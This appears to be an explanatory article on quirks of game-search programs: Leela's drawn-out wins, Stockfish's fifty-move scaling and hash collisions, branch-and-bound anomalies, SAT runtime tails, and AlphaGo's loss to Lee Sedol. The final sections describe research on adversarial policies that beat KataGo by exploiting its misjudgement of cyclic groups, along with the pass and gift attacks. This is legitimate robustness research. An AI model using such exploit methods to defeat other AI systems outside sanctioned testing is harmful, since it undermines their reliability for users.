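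Chess has no winning margin to give up, so Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, wastes moves instead. Minimax engines normally score a quick checkmate above a slow one, but Leela learned from the results of games, and a win in 30 moves counted as much as a win in ten. In the TalkChess thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, one contributor argued that there was nothing to fix. He said that if speed mattered, the game would award 1 point for winning in 100 moves, 1.1 for winning in 90 and so on, and Leela would learn to give checkmate earlier.

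*The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a report on a match between Leela and Stockfish, gives an idea of the size of the effect. In seven pairs of games, White won both games, so each engine won once per pair. Stockfish took 62 moves on average to win, and Leela took 134. Stockfish may have defended better than Leela, which would explain some of the difference.

The neural network may not be the only cause. In TalkChess' *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a contributor points out that a version of the engine Komodo that used Monte Carlo tree search also dragged out its endgames. He recalls that Komodo's developers blamed combining this search with Syzygy tablebases, which store the exact result of positions with few pieces, but not the number of moves to checkmate. A program that looks up several winning moves therefore gets the same result for each, and may pick one that makes no progress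 towards checkmate.

Leela's developers later gave the network an additional output, the moves-left head, which Haque et al. (2021) describe as a prediction of the number of plies remaining in the game. This lets the search choose the faster of two moves that are about equally certain to win. The search has to give the prediction much less weight than the chance of winning, or the program would choose quick, risky wins over slow, safe ones.

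The developers also added an output that predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. A dead draw and a wild position with equal chances both have an expected score of half a point, but the three probabilities distinguish them. A network trained on finished games could therefore learn that certain blocked positions tend to end in draws, without anyone writing a rule for them. Hartston had thought that machines lacked this ability to learn from examples. The network may still evaluate an unusual fortress wrongly if its training games included few similar positions.

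### What Stockfish does about the rule

Stockfish lowers its evaluation gradually as the count rises. TalkChess' *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* (2025) quotes the line of code, which amounts to

new score = score × (1 − count ÷ 212)

with the count in plies. A score of +1.5 falls to +0.93 after 80 plies and to +0.86 after 90. A pawn move that restarts the count and leaves the program at +1.2 therefore becomes attractive well before the limit, while one that leaves it at +0.5 does not.

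The formula treats a fortress like any other position, and a score of +3 is still about +1.6 just before the draw. But this is only the evaluation function's score. The contributor chrisw points out that when the count is at 80 or 90, Stockfish needs only a few milliseconds to search as far as the limit, and it then reports 0 if the position is a draw.

Stockfish can therefore still face Rybka's choice. Another contributor, syzygy, first defended the formula by arguing that lowering the score all the way to 0 would encourage the engine to give away its whole advantage to avoid a draw. He then conceded that the engine will do this anyway once the search finds the draw. The formula can lead the engine to make a less damaging pawn move earlier, but only if one exists.

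Earlier versions of Stockfish lowered the score to 0 at 100 plies. The developers switched to roughly halving it after automated tuning, which adjusts such numbers according to the results of test games, and later tuning left this largely unchanged. According to chrisw, the present formula is plainly wrong at the limit, where the correct score is 0. He suggested a curve that hardly lowers the score for the first 60 plies and then drops to 0 by 100. Both men recognised that the tuning result may mostly reflect what happens at low counts, since a formula that falls in a straight line to 0 at the limit also lowers the score in ordinary positions where the engine is slowly making progress. Positions close to the limit are rare in test games, so even a bad choice there would have little effect on the tuning.

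## Hash tables, processors and random seeds: settings that change the answer

A larger hash table, a second processor or a change in the random numbers behind the table can change which move an engine plays. Unlike search depth, pruning rules and the value of a draw, these settings are not supposed to affect the move. The larger table and second processor should only make the search faster, and the random numbers should make no difference. Solvers that prove their answers correct avoid this problem, but similar settings can change how long they take by a large factor.

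### How two positions can share a key

An engine looks up a position in its hash table by its Zobrist key, which combines random numbers assigned to each piece on each square. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, counts 781 random numbers in the slides *Bug in Multiple Chess Programs*, with 768 for the pieces and 13 for whose turn it is, the castling rights and possible en passant captures.

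A four-digit example shows how two positions can have the same key. Suppose a knight on c3 has the number 0110 and a pawn on d5 has 1101. Exclusive-or puts a 1 wherever the two digits differ, so combining them gives 1011. If a knight on f3 has 0011 and a pawn on e6 has 1000, they also give 1011, so the program can't distinguish the two positions by their keys.

Real keys usually have 64 binary digits, which allows about 1.8 × 10^19 different keys. But there are at least 2^136 legal positions, according to Regan's slides, so on average at least 2^72 positions share each key. This does no harm unless two positions with the same key appear in the same search.

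If the table holds 100 million positions and the program looks up 10 billion others, there are 10^18 pairs. Each pair has one chance in 1.8 × 10^19 of sharing a key, so a search produces about 0.05 false matches on average, or roughly one every 18 searches.

Many engines store only part of the key to save memory. In a copy of Stockfish's source code with a 2025 copyright line, each entry takes up ten bytes, and only two of them (16 bits) hold part of the key. The program uses the full key to determine where in the table to look, and each location holds a cluster of three entries. The release notes for Stockfish 19, a later version, mention no change to this.

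The program compares 16 digits with three entries, so if the table is full, a position that isn't stored has 3 chances in 65,536 of matching one of them by accident. A contributor to the forum thread *Hash collision* (2019) gives the same rate, one false match in 21,845 look-ups. For the 10 billion look-ups above, and clusters of three, the expected numbers are:

| Digits of the key compared | False matches expected |
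|---|---|
| All 64 | 0.05 |
| 32, plus the place in the table | 7 |
| 16, plus the place in the table | 458,000 |

A bigger table doesn't lower the rate once it is full. The programmer Martin Sedlak expected it to, because a bigger table uses more of the key to choose the place, but he found in a simulation that size made no difference. Each place still holds the same number of entries for the program to confuse. H. G. Muller points out in the same thread that size helps only while part of the table is still empty.

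Stockfish's developers have chosen to accept hash collisions. They warn in a code comment that collisions may cause "bizarre blunders" and false reports of checkmate, but that fixing them loses Elo. They add that the risk falls quickly as the table gets larger, though by Muller's argument this is true only until the table fills up. Storing more of each key would leave room for fewer positions, which apparently weakens the engine more than the occasional wrong score does.

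A false match often just slows the search down, because the program takes only the stored move from the entry and tries it first. An illegal move can be worse. Robert Hyatt explains in the forum thread *hash collisions* (2020) that his engine Crafty could end up with two kings on one side if it made and then took back an illegal castling move, so it checks stored moves before playing them. John Stanback estimated in the same thread that his engine Wasp would get 360 false matches an hour on tournament hardware, though his own figures give about 84. He added a full check that the stored move is legal, which slowed Wasp by only about 1%.

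### Regan's anomalies

Regan collected positions in which engines gave absurd scores that seemed to depend on the hash table. In *Chess Engine Anomalies, evidently caused by hash-table collisions and effects of multithreading* (2007), he describes running Deep Fritz 10 with a 1,024-megabyte hash table on a drawn endgame. White has just won a second pawn, but Black's knight keeps the white king shut in. If White frees the king, Black gives up the knight for a pawn, leaving White with a bishop and a rook's pawn that can't win.

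On three processor cores, Deep Fritz put White 7.49 pawns ahead, which normally means White is about to get a new queen. As Regan stepped through the moves, the score rose above 10. On a single core, the same program gave about +2.50, a normal score for being two pawns up. Regan could reproduce the effect after restarting the program, but not exactly, and sometimes the high score appeared only at great search depth. Deep Blue's parallel searches were similarly hard to repeat. Regan suspected a "bandwagon effect", in which a wrong score spreads through the hash table until many entries contain it.

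Another of Regan's examples, which needs only one processor, comes from his analysis of the second game of the 2006 world championship match between Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik. With White to play the 75th move, the engine Toga II evaluated the position differently with a 64-megabyte hash table than with a 32-megabyte one. Regan then set up the same position without the previous move, so that the fifty-move count started later. This changed the evaluation function by a minuscule amount, but enough to reverse the effect of the table size, which he called a "Digital Butterfly Effect".

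Most wrong scores never get that far. *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs*, Regan's account of this position, explains why minimax usually removes them. Suppose a false match makes one of White's moves look nine pawns better than it is. White would choose that move, so the position before it also looks excellent for White. One ply higher, though, Black picks a different move if there is one. If the false score makes a white move look too bad, White picks another move, and nothing changes unless the misjudged move was the only good one.

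In the Topalov–Kramnik position, White gives one check after another and Black often has only one playable reply, so Black has no other move that would avoid the false score. The position also has a horizon effect. In one line White gives up the queen and is left with a bishop and a knight against a bare king, worth at least 6.5 points. The quiescence search stops there because no captures are available, but Black's next move attacks both pieces and wins one of them, which is enough to draw. White can push that loss past the search limit by giving more checks first. Regan reports that most engines still score the position sensibly, except with particular table settings.

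His evidence that the table affects the score is good, but he can't be sure that false matches are the reason. Changing the table's size also changes which entries the program overwrites, and losing different correct results can be enough to change a search. For Deep Fritz, the comparison with a single core points at least as much to a fault in how the threads share the table. One thread can read an entry while another is still writing it, and get the score of one position with the depth of another. Stockfish allows this too, because making the threads wait for each other would slow the search.

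Hyatt would look for a fault of that kind first. When a participant in the 2020 thread reported that an engine had blundered into checkmate on several processors, Hyatt thought a timing bug was the most likely cause. He said that "hash collision" was usually a euphemism for an "unexplained bug of unknown origin" and that he didn't know of any real game in which someone had traced a problem to a shared key. Regan describes a 2005 tournament game that the engine Shredder lost after giving away a bishop, which he attributes to a collision. He reproduced the blunder, but only with a tiny 2-megabyte table. It was still the only case he knew of in which a reproducible collision had made a major program lose a high-level game.

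### Could the random numbers be to blame?

Regan then asked whether the numbers in the keys were random enough. An engine's 781 numbers total about 50,000 bits, but a generator produces all of them from a short program and a starting value. The keys look random but have very low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that can produce the data.

Regan conjectures that, with simple keys, the positions that collide might turn up together more often in the same search, or at more critical points in it. He doesn't claim that simple keys cause more collisions, since the generators pass the usual statistical tests. If his conjecture is right, simple generators might also cause "unwanted emergence" in other digital simulations that need a smooth random background, such as simulations of molecules. On his overview page, *Computer Chess*, he marks these ideas as speculative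 and warns that they may be proved wrong.

None of his examples tests the conjecture. He found that he could change Toga's behaviour by rotating or reflecting the board, which leaves the chess problem the same but gives every position a different key. This is evidence that the keys matter, but any set of keys, even a random one, produces some collisions, and a different set produces different ones. To test the generator, someone would have to run the same engine with many sets of generated keys and many sets of truly random keys, and compare how often it misbehaves with each kind. Regan proposed a similar experiment, on up to billions of positions, but hadn't tested the assumption that random keys behave best. His slides also mention an awkward case, the engine Glaurung, which used a well-regarded generator called the Mersenne Twister.

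He paused the research in 2010 to work on detecting cheating in chess. The 2012 blog post *Digital Butterflies and PRGs* took up the idea of using chess engines to test random-number generators. The anomalies don't depend on the conjecture, though, because a fast table, a short key and a position full of forced replies can produce them with any generator.

### Hyatt and Cozzie's deliberate errors

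In 2005 Hyatt and Anthony Cozzie, the programmer of the engine Zappa, published an experiment on how many false matches a search can tolerate before it chooses a worse move. They had first planned to compare fewer digits of the key, as Hyatt explains in the forum thread *Comparing results*, but this produced hardly any errors in some endgames. Blocked pawns leave so few different positions to search that the program nearly always found the right entry.

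So Hyatt and Cozzie introduced the errors themselves. To get one error per 1,000 look-ups, the program did 999 normally. On the thousandth, it scrambled the key, went to the wrong place in the table, and accepted whatever it found there as a match. Hyatt ran the test with Crafty, and Cozzie got similar results with Zappa.

Hyatt recalls that one error per million positions caused no problems and that one per 10,000 had very little effect. Elsewhere in *Comparing results*, Muller refers to Hyatt's report that even one in 1,000 had no measurable effect. Stockfish's one false match in about 22,000 look-ups is well below that rate. Hyatt's explanation is that search trees are so large and redundant that most errors disappear on the way up the tree, and Regan accepts the finding.

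Other programmers in the thread thought the experiment answered the wrong question. One was more interested in how many digits of the key an engine has to store. Hyatt replied that this depends on the table size, the length of the search and other details that vary by program. A participant in the 2019 thread also noticed that Hyatt's article on the experiment reports wrong moves and scores with 32-digit keys and none with 64. This seems to conflict with Hyatt's later view that 32 digits are more than enough, but both can be true if most of the wrong moves were nearly as good as the right ones.

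*ulfdtybu transposition table key width* (2016) compares the normal Stockfish, which stores 16 digits of the key in its transposition table, with a version that stores 32. Both tables had the same number of clusters, and both versions ran on a single thread, which rules out differences in timing. Each version ranked Black's 20 possible replies to 1. e4. The rankings were identical up to depth 11 and differed at every depth from 12 on. The versions disagreed about the best reply at 13 of the 21 depths from 16 to 36.

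This matters less than it seems to, because the normal version's own first choice changed nine times over the same depths. Black has several good replies to 1. e4 with nearly equal scores, so a tiny disturbance can change which one ranks first. The comparison gives no reason to think that either version plays better, but a user can't treat the engine's first choice in such a position as the settled result of a 36-ply search.

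Hyatt and Cozzie's result and Regan's examples are compatible, because an error rate that does no harm in ordinary positions can still matter in a rare position where every reply is forced. Someone analysing that endgame can't ignore the errors, even though they can be ignored when judging how strong the engine is.

### The same position with a different past

A longer key would not prevent every wrong score from the table. Sometimes the program finds exactly the position it was looking for, but the score, which was correct when it was stored, is now wrong. Programmers call this the graph-history interaction problem.

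It arises because a position's value can depend on how the players reached it. A draw by repetition depends on which positions have already occurred, and a draw under the fifty-move rule depends on the move count, but the Zobrist key includes neither of these.

Suppose White is winning, but in one line the winning manoeuvre passes through a position that has already occurred. The program scores the line as a draw and stores 0 for the position where the manoeuvre starts. Elsewhere in the tree it reaches that starting position by another route, along which the manoeuvre repeats nothing and should score +5, but it finds the stored 0 and avoids a win. The program may also make the opposite error, storing +5 early on and reusing it when the fifty-move limit is only a few plies away and there is no time left to win.

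Stockfish blundered a tournament game because of stored scores very close to the fifty-move limit. After a user reported the game, joergoster (2020) changed the code in *Dev Builds » 20200109-1848*. Storing the move count with each position would address the problem, but this generally loses Elo, according to the note on the change. The program would have to search the same position twice if it reached it with counts of 20 and 22, although the difference almost never matters.

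In the thread *Graph History Interaction 2 questions*, Hyatt wrote that the problem affects every program that uses hashing and seems unsolvable without destroying the benefit of the table. Another programmer, Uri Blass, thought at least part of the fifty-move problem could be solved. For instance, an engine could ignore stored scores when the count is near its limit, and the table would still work normally in nearly all positions.

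The graph-history problem arises from combining parts that are each correct. The key identifies the position correctly, the stored score was right for the line that produced it, and the code includes the rules on draws. The error occurs because the program reuses scores regardless of how the position was reached, which is also what makes the table so useful.

### More processors, slower search

Chess engines can make these mistakes because they stop before they have proved anything, but some other search programs run until they have a proof. Branch and bound is a standard method for problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The program splits the problem into smaller ones and calculates a bound for each, a length that no trip in that part can beat. When it finds a complete trip, it drops every part whose bound is no better than that trip's length. It ends up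 with the shortest length whatever order it works in.

The order can still change the amount of work enormously. In *Anomalies In Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, Ten-Hwang Lai and Sartaj Sahni showed that adding processors can make a program slower, or can speed it up by more than the increase in processors. They ran experiments on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable load that fits a weight limit.

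A small invented example shows both effects. The program keeps a list of subproblems and always takes the newest. Splitting the original problem gives A and B, with A at the top of the list. Splitting A gives a single subproblem, S, which is the best solution and good enough to rule out B. B has 100 more subproblems below it, which contain no solution, and each of them splits into two or not at all.

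With one processor, the program takes three steps. It splits the original problem, splits A, then solves S and drops B. With two processors, it works on A and B at the same time in the second step. If it puts S on the list first and B's two parts on top, both processors take B's parts next, then the parts of those, and so on. S stays at the bottom of the list for 50 steps while they go through all 100 subproblems, so the program finishes after 53 steps instead of three.

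With the two branches swapped, the 100 useless subproblems are below A and S is below B. One processor has to go through everything under A before it reaches B, so it needs 104 steps to finish. Two processors work on A and B at the same time, S goes on top of the list, and they finish in three steps, almost 35 times faster.

In both versions, every processor does work that looks useful, and the program follows its rules exactly. The second processor changes the order of the list, and that order determines how soon the program finds a solution that rules out the remaining subproblems. Such anomalies are less common in programs that always take the subproblem with the best bound instead of the newest, but even these programs may have to break ties between subproblems with equally good bounds.

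Integer programming, in which some or all of the unknowns must be whole numbers, gives solvers many such ties. Airlines and factories use it for scheduling, and most solvers are built around branch and bound. Listing the variables in a different order leaves the problem mathematically the same, but the solver may break a tie differently, split the problem on another variable and search a completely different tree. Changing the random seed has the same effect. A developer who compares two versions of a solver with one seed and one ordering can therefore mistake luck for an improvement, and has to repeat the test with several seeds and orderings.

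### Heavy tails and restarts

In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes and colleagues studied the effect of the random seed by running a randomised search many times on the same problem. The search filled in unknowns one at a time, backtracked when it got stuck, and used the seed to choose between options that looked equally good. Many runs finished quickly, but a few took vastly longer. The running times were heavy-tailed, meaning that very long runs were rare but far more common than in a bell-shaped distribution.

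Early mistakes can produce such a distribution. If the program makes a wrong choice near the top of the tree, it may have to search everything below that choice before it can undo it. In a simplified case, half of all runs take 4 seconds, a quarter take 16, an eighth take 64, and so on. Each worse mistake is half as likely but takes four times as long to undo, so it adds twice as much to the average. The first group adds 4 × ½ = 2 seconds, the second adds 16 × ¼ = 4, the third adds 8, and so on without limit. The average is therefore infinite, even though half the runs finish in 4 seconds. A real search is finite, so its average is too, but a few very long runs can dominate it.

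The remedy is to abandon any run that has not finished after 4 seconds and start again with a new seed. Each attempt then has an even chance of success, so the program needs two attempts on average, or 8 seconds.

| Time elapsed | Unfinished without restarts | Unfinished with a restart every 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 16 seconds | 25% | 6.25% |
| 64 seconds | 12.5% | 0.0015% |
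| 1,024 seconds | 3.1% | practically 0% |

Restarts work here because the long runs come from unlucky seeds, and a new seed may give a shorter run. They don't help if the problem is hard for every seed. If every run needs an hour, a program that restarts from scratch every minute never finishes. So solvers commonly increase the time limit gradually or keep some information from earlier attempts.

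The length of a single run is as hard to predict from the code as a chess engine's move, but a good restart limit is easy to calculate from the measured distribution of run lengths.

### Where random problems become hard

Some problems are hard whatever the seed, and researchers can roughly identify the hard ones in one well-studied family, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has variables that are either true or false, and conditions called clauses. Each clause names three variables and requires at least one of them to have the value stated for it, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The solver has to find values that satisfy all the clauses or prove that none exist.

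For randomly generated clauses, the difficulty depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable. With few clauses, there are many solutions and the solver soon finds one. With very many, it runs into contradictions after setting a few variables and can quickly prove that there is no solution. At about 4.26 clauses per variable, large problems change rather abruptly from nearly always having a solution to almost never having one. The hardest problems for backtracking solvers lie close to this point, where a solver can set many variables before an early choice turns out to be wrong.

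A short calculation predicts part of this. Random values satisfy a clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of three values violates it. With n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions is therefore

2^n × (7/8)^m

The average number of solutions falls below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable, so large random problems above that ratio almost never have a solution. The true threshold is lower, because a small share of problems with huge numbers of solutions pulls the average up. With 100 variables and 426 clauses, for example, the formula gives an average of about 250,000 solutions, although many such problems have none.

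Researchers needed experiments to find the figure of 4.26, and methods from statistical physics later gave almost the same value. The figure predicts how large random problems behave as a group, but two problems with 4.26 clauses per variable can still take the same solver very different amounts of time. Problems from industry are not random, so their ratio of clauses to variables is a much poorer guide to how hard they are.

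## AlphaGo and KataGo: superhuman Go programs that miss a simple loss

A modern Go program uses its network's priors to guide its search, so it may barely examine a strong reply that the network rates as very unlikely. This probably contributed to the only game that DeepMind's AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in their five-game match in Seoul in March 2016.

### Move 78

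AlphaGo had won the first three games. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), writes in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that it held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Then Lee, playing White, wedged a stone into the centre at move 78. Commentators called the move brilliant. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180.

DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that the chance of anyone playing move 78 was 1 in 10,000. Suppose AlphaGo's search used that figure as the move's prior and followed KataGo's selection rule, which gives an untried move a bonus of 1.1 × prior × √visits. Suppose also that White's most promising reply has an average value of 0.40 and that the program assigns 0.30 to untried moves. A move with a prior of 0.01 would then get its first visit after about 200 visits to the position, and one with a prior of 0.0001 after more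 than 800,000. AlphaGo's rule and constants were different, so this shows only the rough size of the effect.

The low prior can explain why AlphaGo failed to predict the move, but not why it misjudged the positions afterwards. Once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo searched from the new position, so every visit took the stone into account. In tweets that day, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis said the value network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate "dived" only at move 87. So the value network was also wrong for eight moves, and the search didn't correct it in time.

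After that, AlphaGo played several moves that threw away points and could have worked only if Lee had missed an obvious answer. A program that counts only wins can rate such a move above a sound one that loses by two points.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a game review on a commercial site, reports that KataGo still gives Black (AlphaGo) a comfortable lead after move 78, Lee's famous move. If that evaluation is right, AlphaGo was still winning at that point and lost because it answered badly. One engine's evaluation is not proof, but KataGo is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016.

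David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said that because AlphaGo learns from self-play, it is "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur", according to the news site beSUCCESS.

### Search traps

Six years earlier, *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) had described a more general way for Monte Carlo tree search to miss a loss. If a move lets the opponent force a win within k plies, the position after that move is a level-k search trap. In a level-3 trap, for example, the opponent can make a move and then win on their next turn, whatever the player replies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before the bad move is certain to find a level-k trap.

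They found that such traps are common in chess. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions reached after 47 plies contained one at level 5 or below. They then took one position for each level and compared the values that UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, gave to the trap move and to its first choice. The correct value for the trap move was −1, a certain loss, in every position.

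| Level of the trap | UCT's first choice | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT might have visited the trap move too rarely, so the researchers started the search inside the trap, where every visit had to deal with it. UCT solved the level-3 trap. At levels 5 and 7, it usually still rated the lost position above −0.15 after examining ten times as many positions as minimax needed. Nearly 70% of its visits in the level-5 trap, and nearly 95% in the level-7 trap, were to positions deeper than the forced win.

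A small calculation suggests why two more plies matter so much. Suppose every position has 35 moves, the opponent always has only one that keeps the forced win, and the program begins by trying moves at random. In a level-3 trap, the opponent's correct first move leads to the win in one out of 35 tries, so its average result differs from those of the other moves by about 0.03, and the program needs roughly a thousand visits to detect the gap. In a level-5 trap, the opponent has to find two more correct moves after the first, which happens once in 1,225 tries. The gap shrinks to 0.0008, which takes more than a million visits to detect. Minimax doesn't average results, so finding one forced win for the opponent is enough for it to reject the move that allows it.

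A companion paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), notes that attempts to match UCT's success in Go had failed in chess. Neural networks later made the method very strong at chess too. But if the network gives a refutation a very low prior, the search may take longer to find it than if it had tried moves at random.

Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps were highly unlikely in Go, because territory across the whole board decides the result and no single move ends the game the way checkmate does. They were right by their own definition of a trap, but a Go player can lose so many stones at once that the rest of the game no longer matters. A later attack on KataGo relied on this.

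### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A cyclic group is a closed ring of stones with enemy stones inside it. If those stones are safe and more enemy stones surround the ring from outside, it may run out of liberties, and its owner can lose a large part of the board in one move.

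Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023, first published in 2022). They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it, and during a game their program could only place stones or pass.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program, or adversary, instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search used KataGo's own network to choose the reply, whereas an ordinary search would assume a good reply. The adversary could therefore find moves that a sensible opponent would punish but KataGo would not. It started from random play and at first lost almost every game, so the researchers trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever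 it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or one with more search visits per move.

The first adversary they trained this way won through a technicality. It took one corner and left a few stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo's network passed without removing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for the larger area because it still contained the stray stones. The trick worked in 99.9% of games against the network without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

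The researchers repeated the training against this protected version and got an adversary that used a completely different method. It gets KataGo to build a ring around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The method also works against the ordinary version, which has no ban on passing, as these results show. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
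|---|---|---|
| Network only, no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

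Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each was searching with 100,000 visits per move.

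The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the attack from the human player's side. The player starts filling the ring's liberties even if the race to capture looks hopeless. The program plays elsewhere, often making the slack moves typical of a program that is far ahead, until it is too late to save the ring.

The trained adversary did much worse than Pelrine against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong, whereas a person can adapt. The weakness can't be a quirk of KataGo's code, because human players have since used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, also lists Golaxy.

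As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and analysing with KataGo since 2019. They expected to find some weaknesses, since no program can play a game as complex as Go perfectly, and one of them, Michael Dennis, had inspired the project by constructing a board position to confuse KataGo. But they found this weakness only by training an adversary.

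### Why more search helped only in part

In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and then drops sharply, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. AlphaGo's estimate also stayed too high after move 78, but KataGo's error is far larger and lasts much longer.

Search can correct a wrong estimate only by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly. Suppose White needs eight more moves to fill the ring's liberties and KataGo, playing Black, keeps playing elsewhere. The capture is then 15 plies away. If the network does not detect the danger, it is unlikely to give White's filling moves high priors, so few visits follow them to the end. The search is also unlikely to explore Black's rescuing moves much, because every other move appears to win as well.

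Suppose the search needs ten times as many visits to look one pair of moves further along this line (an invented figure). Going from 4,096 visits to 10 million, an increase of about 2,400 times, then gains between three and four pairs of moves. The extra depth saves the ring only if it can still escape at that stage. More search should therefore rescue only some games, which fits the fall in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%. With only 50 games at the highest setting, the true rate there could be from about 58% to 84%.

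Minimax would not solve this problem, although it handles the chess traps well. A Go position has about 250 legal moves. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta has to score over 15 million positions to search five plies, so a search of 10 million positions would cover only four. The search has to be selective to get near the capture, and KataGo's search selects moves with the help of the same network that evaluates the ring incorrectly.

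### Training against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play training games to start from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In one test it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it began to win again, still by capturing rings.

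In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated this with later networks, which had more than twice as much of the special training. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, gives the December 2023 result for the higher number of visits.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
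| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Each network faced a different adversary, and the later adversaries had more training, so the rising figures do not mean that KataGo was getting worse. They do show that the special training, at the scale Wu was using, had not removed the weakness by mid-2024.

Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, which they called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and relies on capturing one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Against more search, it worked less well than the cyclic attacks, probably because the losing sequence is much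 shorter. KataGo had trained under the rule against repeating positions, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

Next they tried to exhaust the possible attacks by training KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the previous round's adversary, usually in more than 95% of games, but the protection was incomplete. The last adversary still won 42% of its games against the last version at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, from outside the nine rounds, needed less than 5% of KataGo's computing power to win 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only won 4% at 4,096.

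All the adversaries in the nine rounds attacked rings, varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but what KataGo learned about one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to another.

Their third defence was a new kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so it seemed plausible that the network had trouble following a ring all the way round. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) similarly argues that circular patterns often cover much of the board and require a global view. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players, but an adversary trained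 against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

These results are from 2024 and earlier, and KataGo has changed considerably since then. According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support transformer networks came out in July 2026. The first transformers joined the main training run in August and are stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. The site also reports that they may be weaker than they should be because of training problems, which the developers are trying to fix.

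The site's ratings do not show whether the new networks resist cyclic attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, where cyclic groups are rare. A network could gain hundreds of Elo points without judging cyclic groups any better. The vision-transformer experiment gives reason to doubt that the new design alone will solve the problem, though that program was much weaker than KataGo.

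In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because people have added many examples to its training. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. A race between groups can depend on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, the size of their eyes and whether other groups are involved. These features combine in far too many ways for hand-made examples to cover, so he expects the network to still misjudge some unusual cyclic positions.

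### A flaw of the network or of the whole program

The network makes the initial mistake, since it loses every game to the adversary when it plays without search. Wang and colleagues also compared its internal activity on a cyclic position and on one that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25 and clearly different in a few channels of layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way, which suggests that they are related to the error.

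Wu's theory is that the network learned to count liberties in a way that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for loops. Suppose, for example, that each stone passes its neighbour a running total of the liberties so far. Along a chain with two ends, each liberty is counted once. In a closed ring, the total comes back around and the same liberties are added again, so a ring with six liberties may seem to have twelve. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network counts this way.

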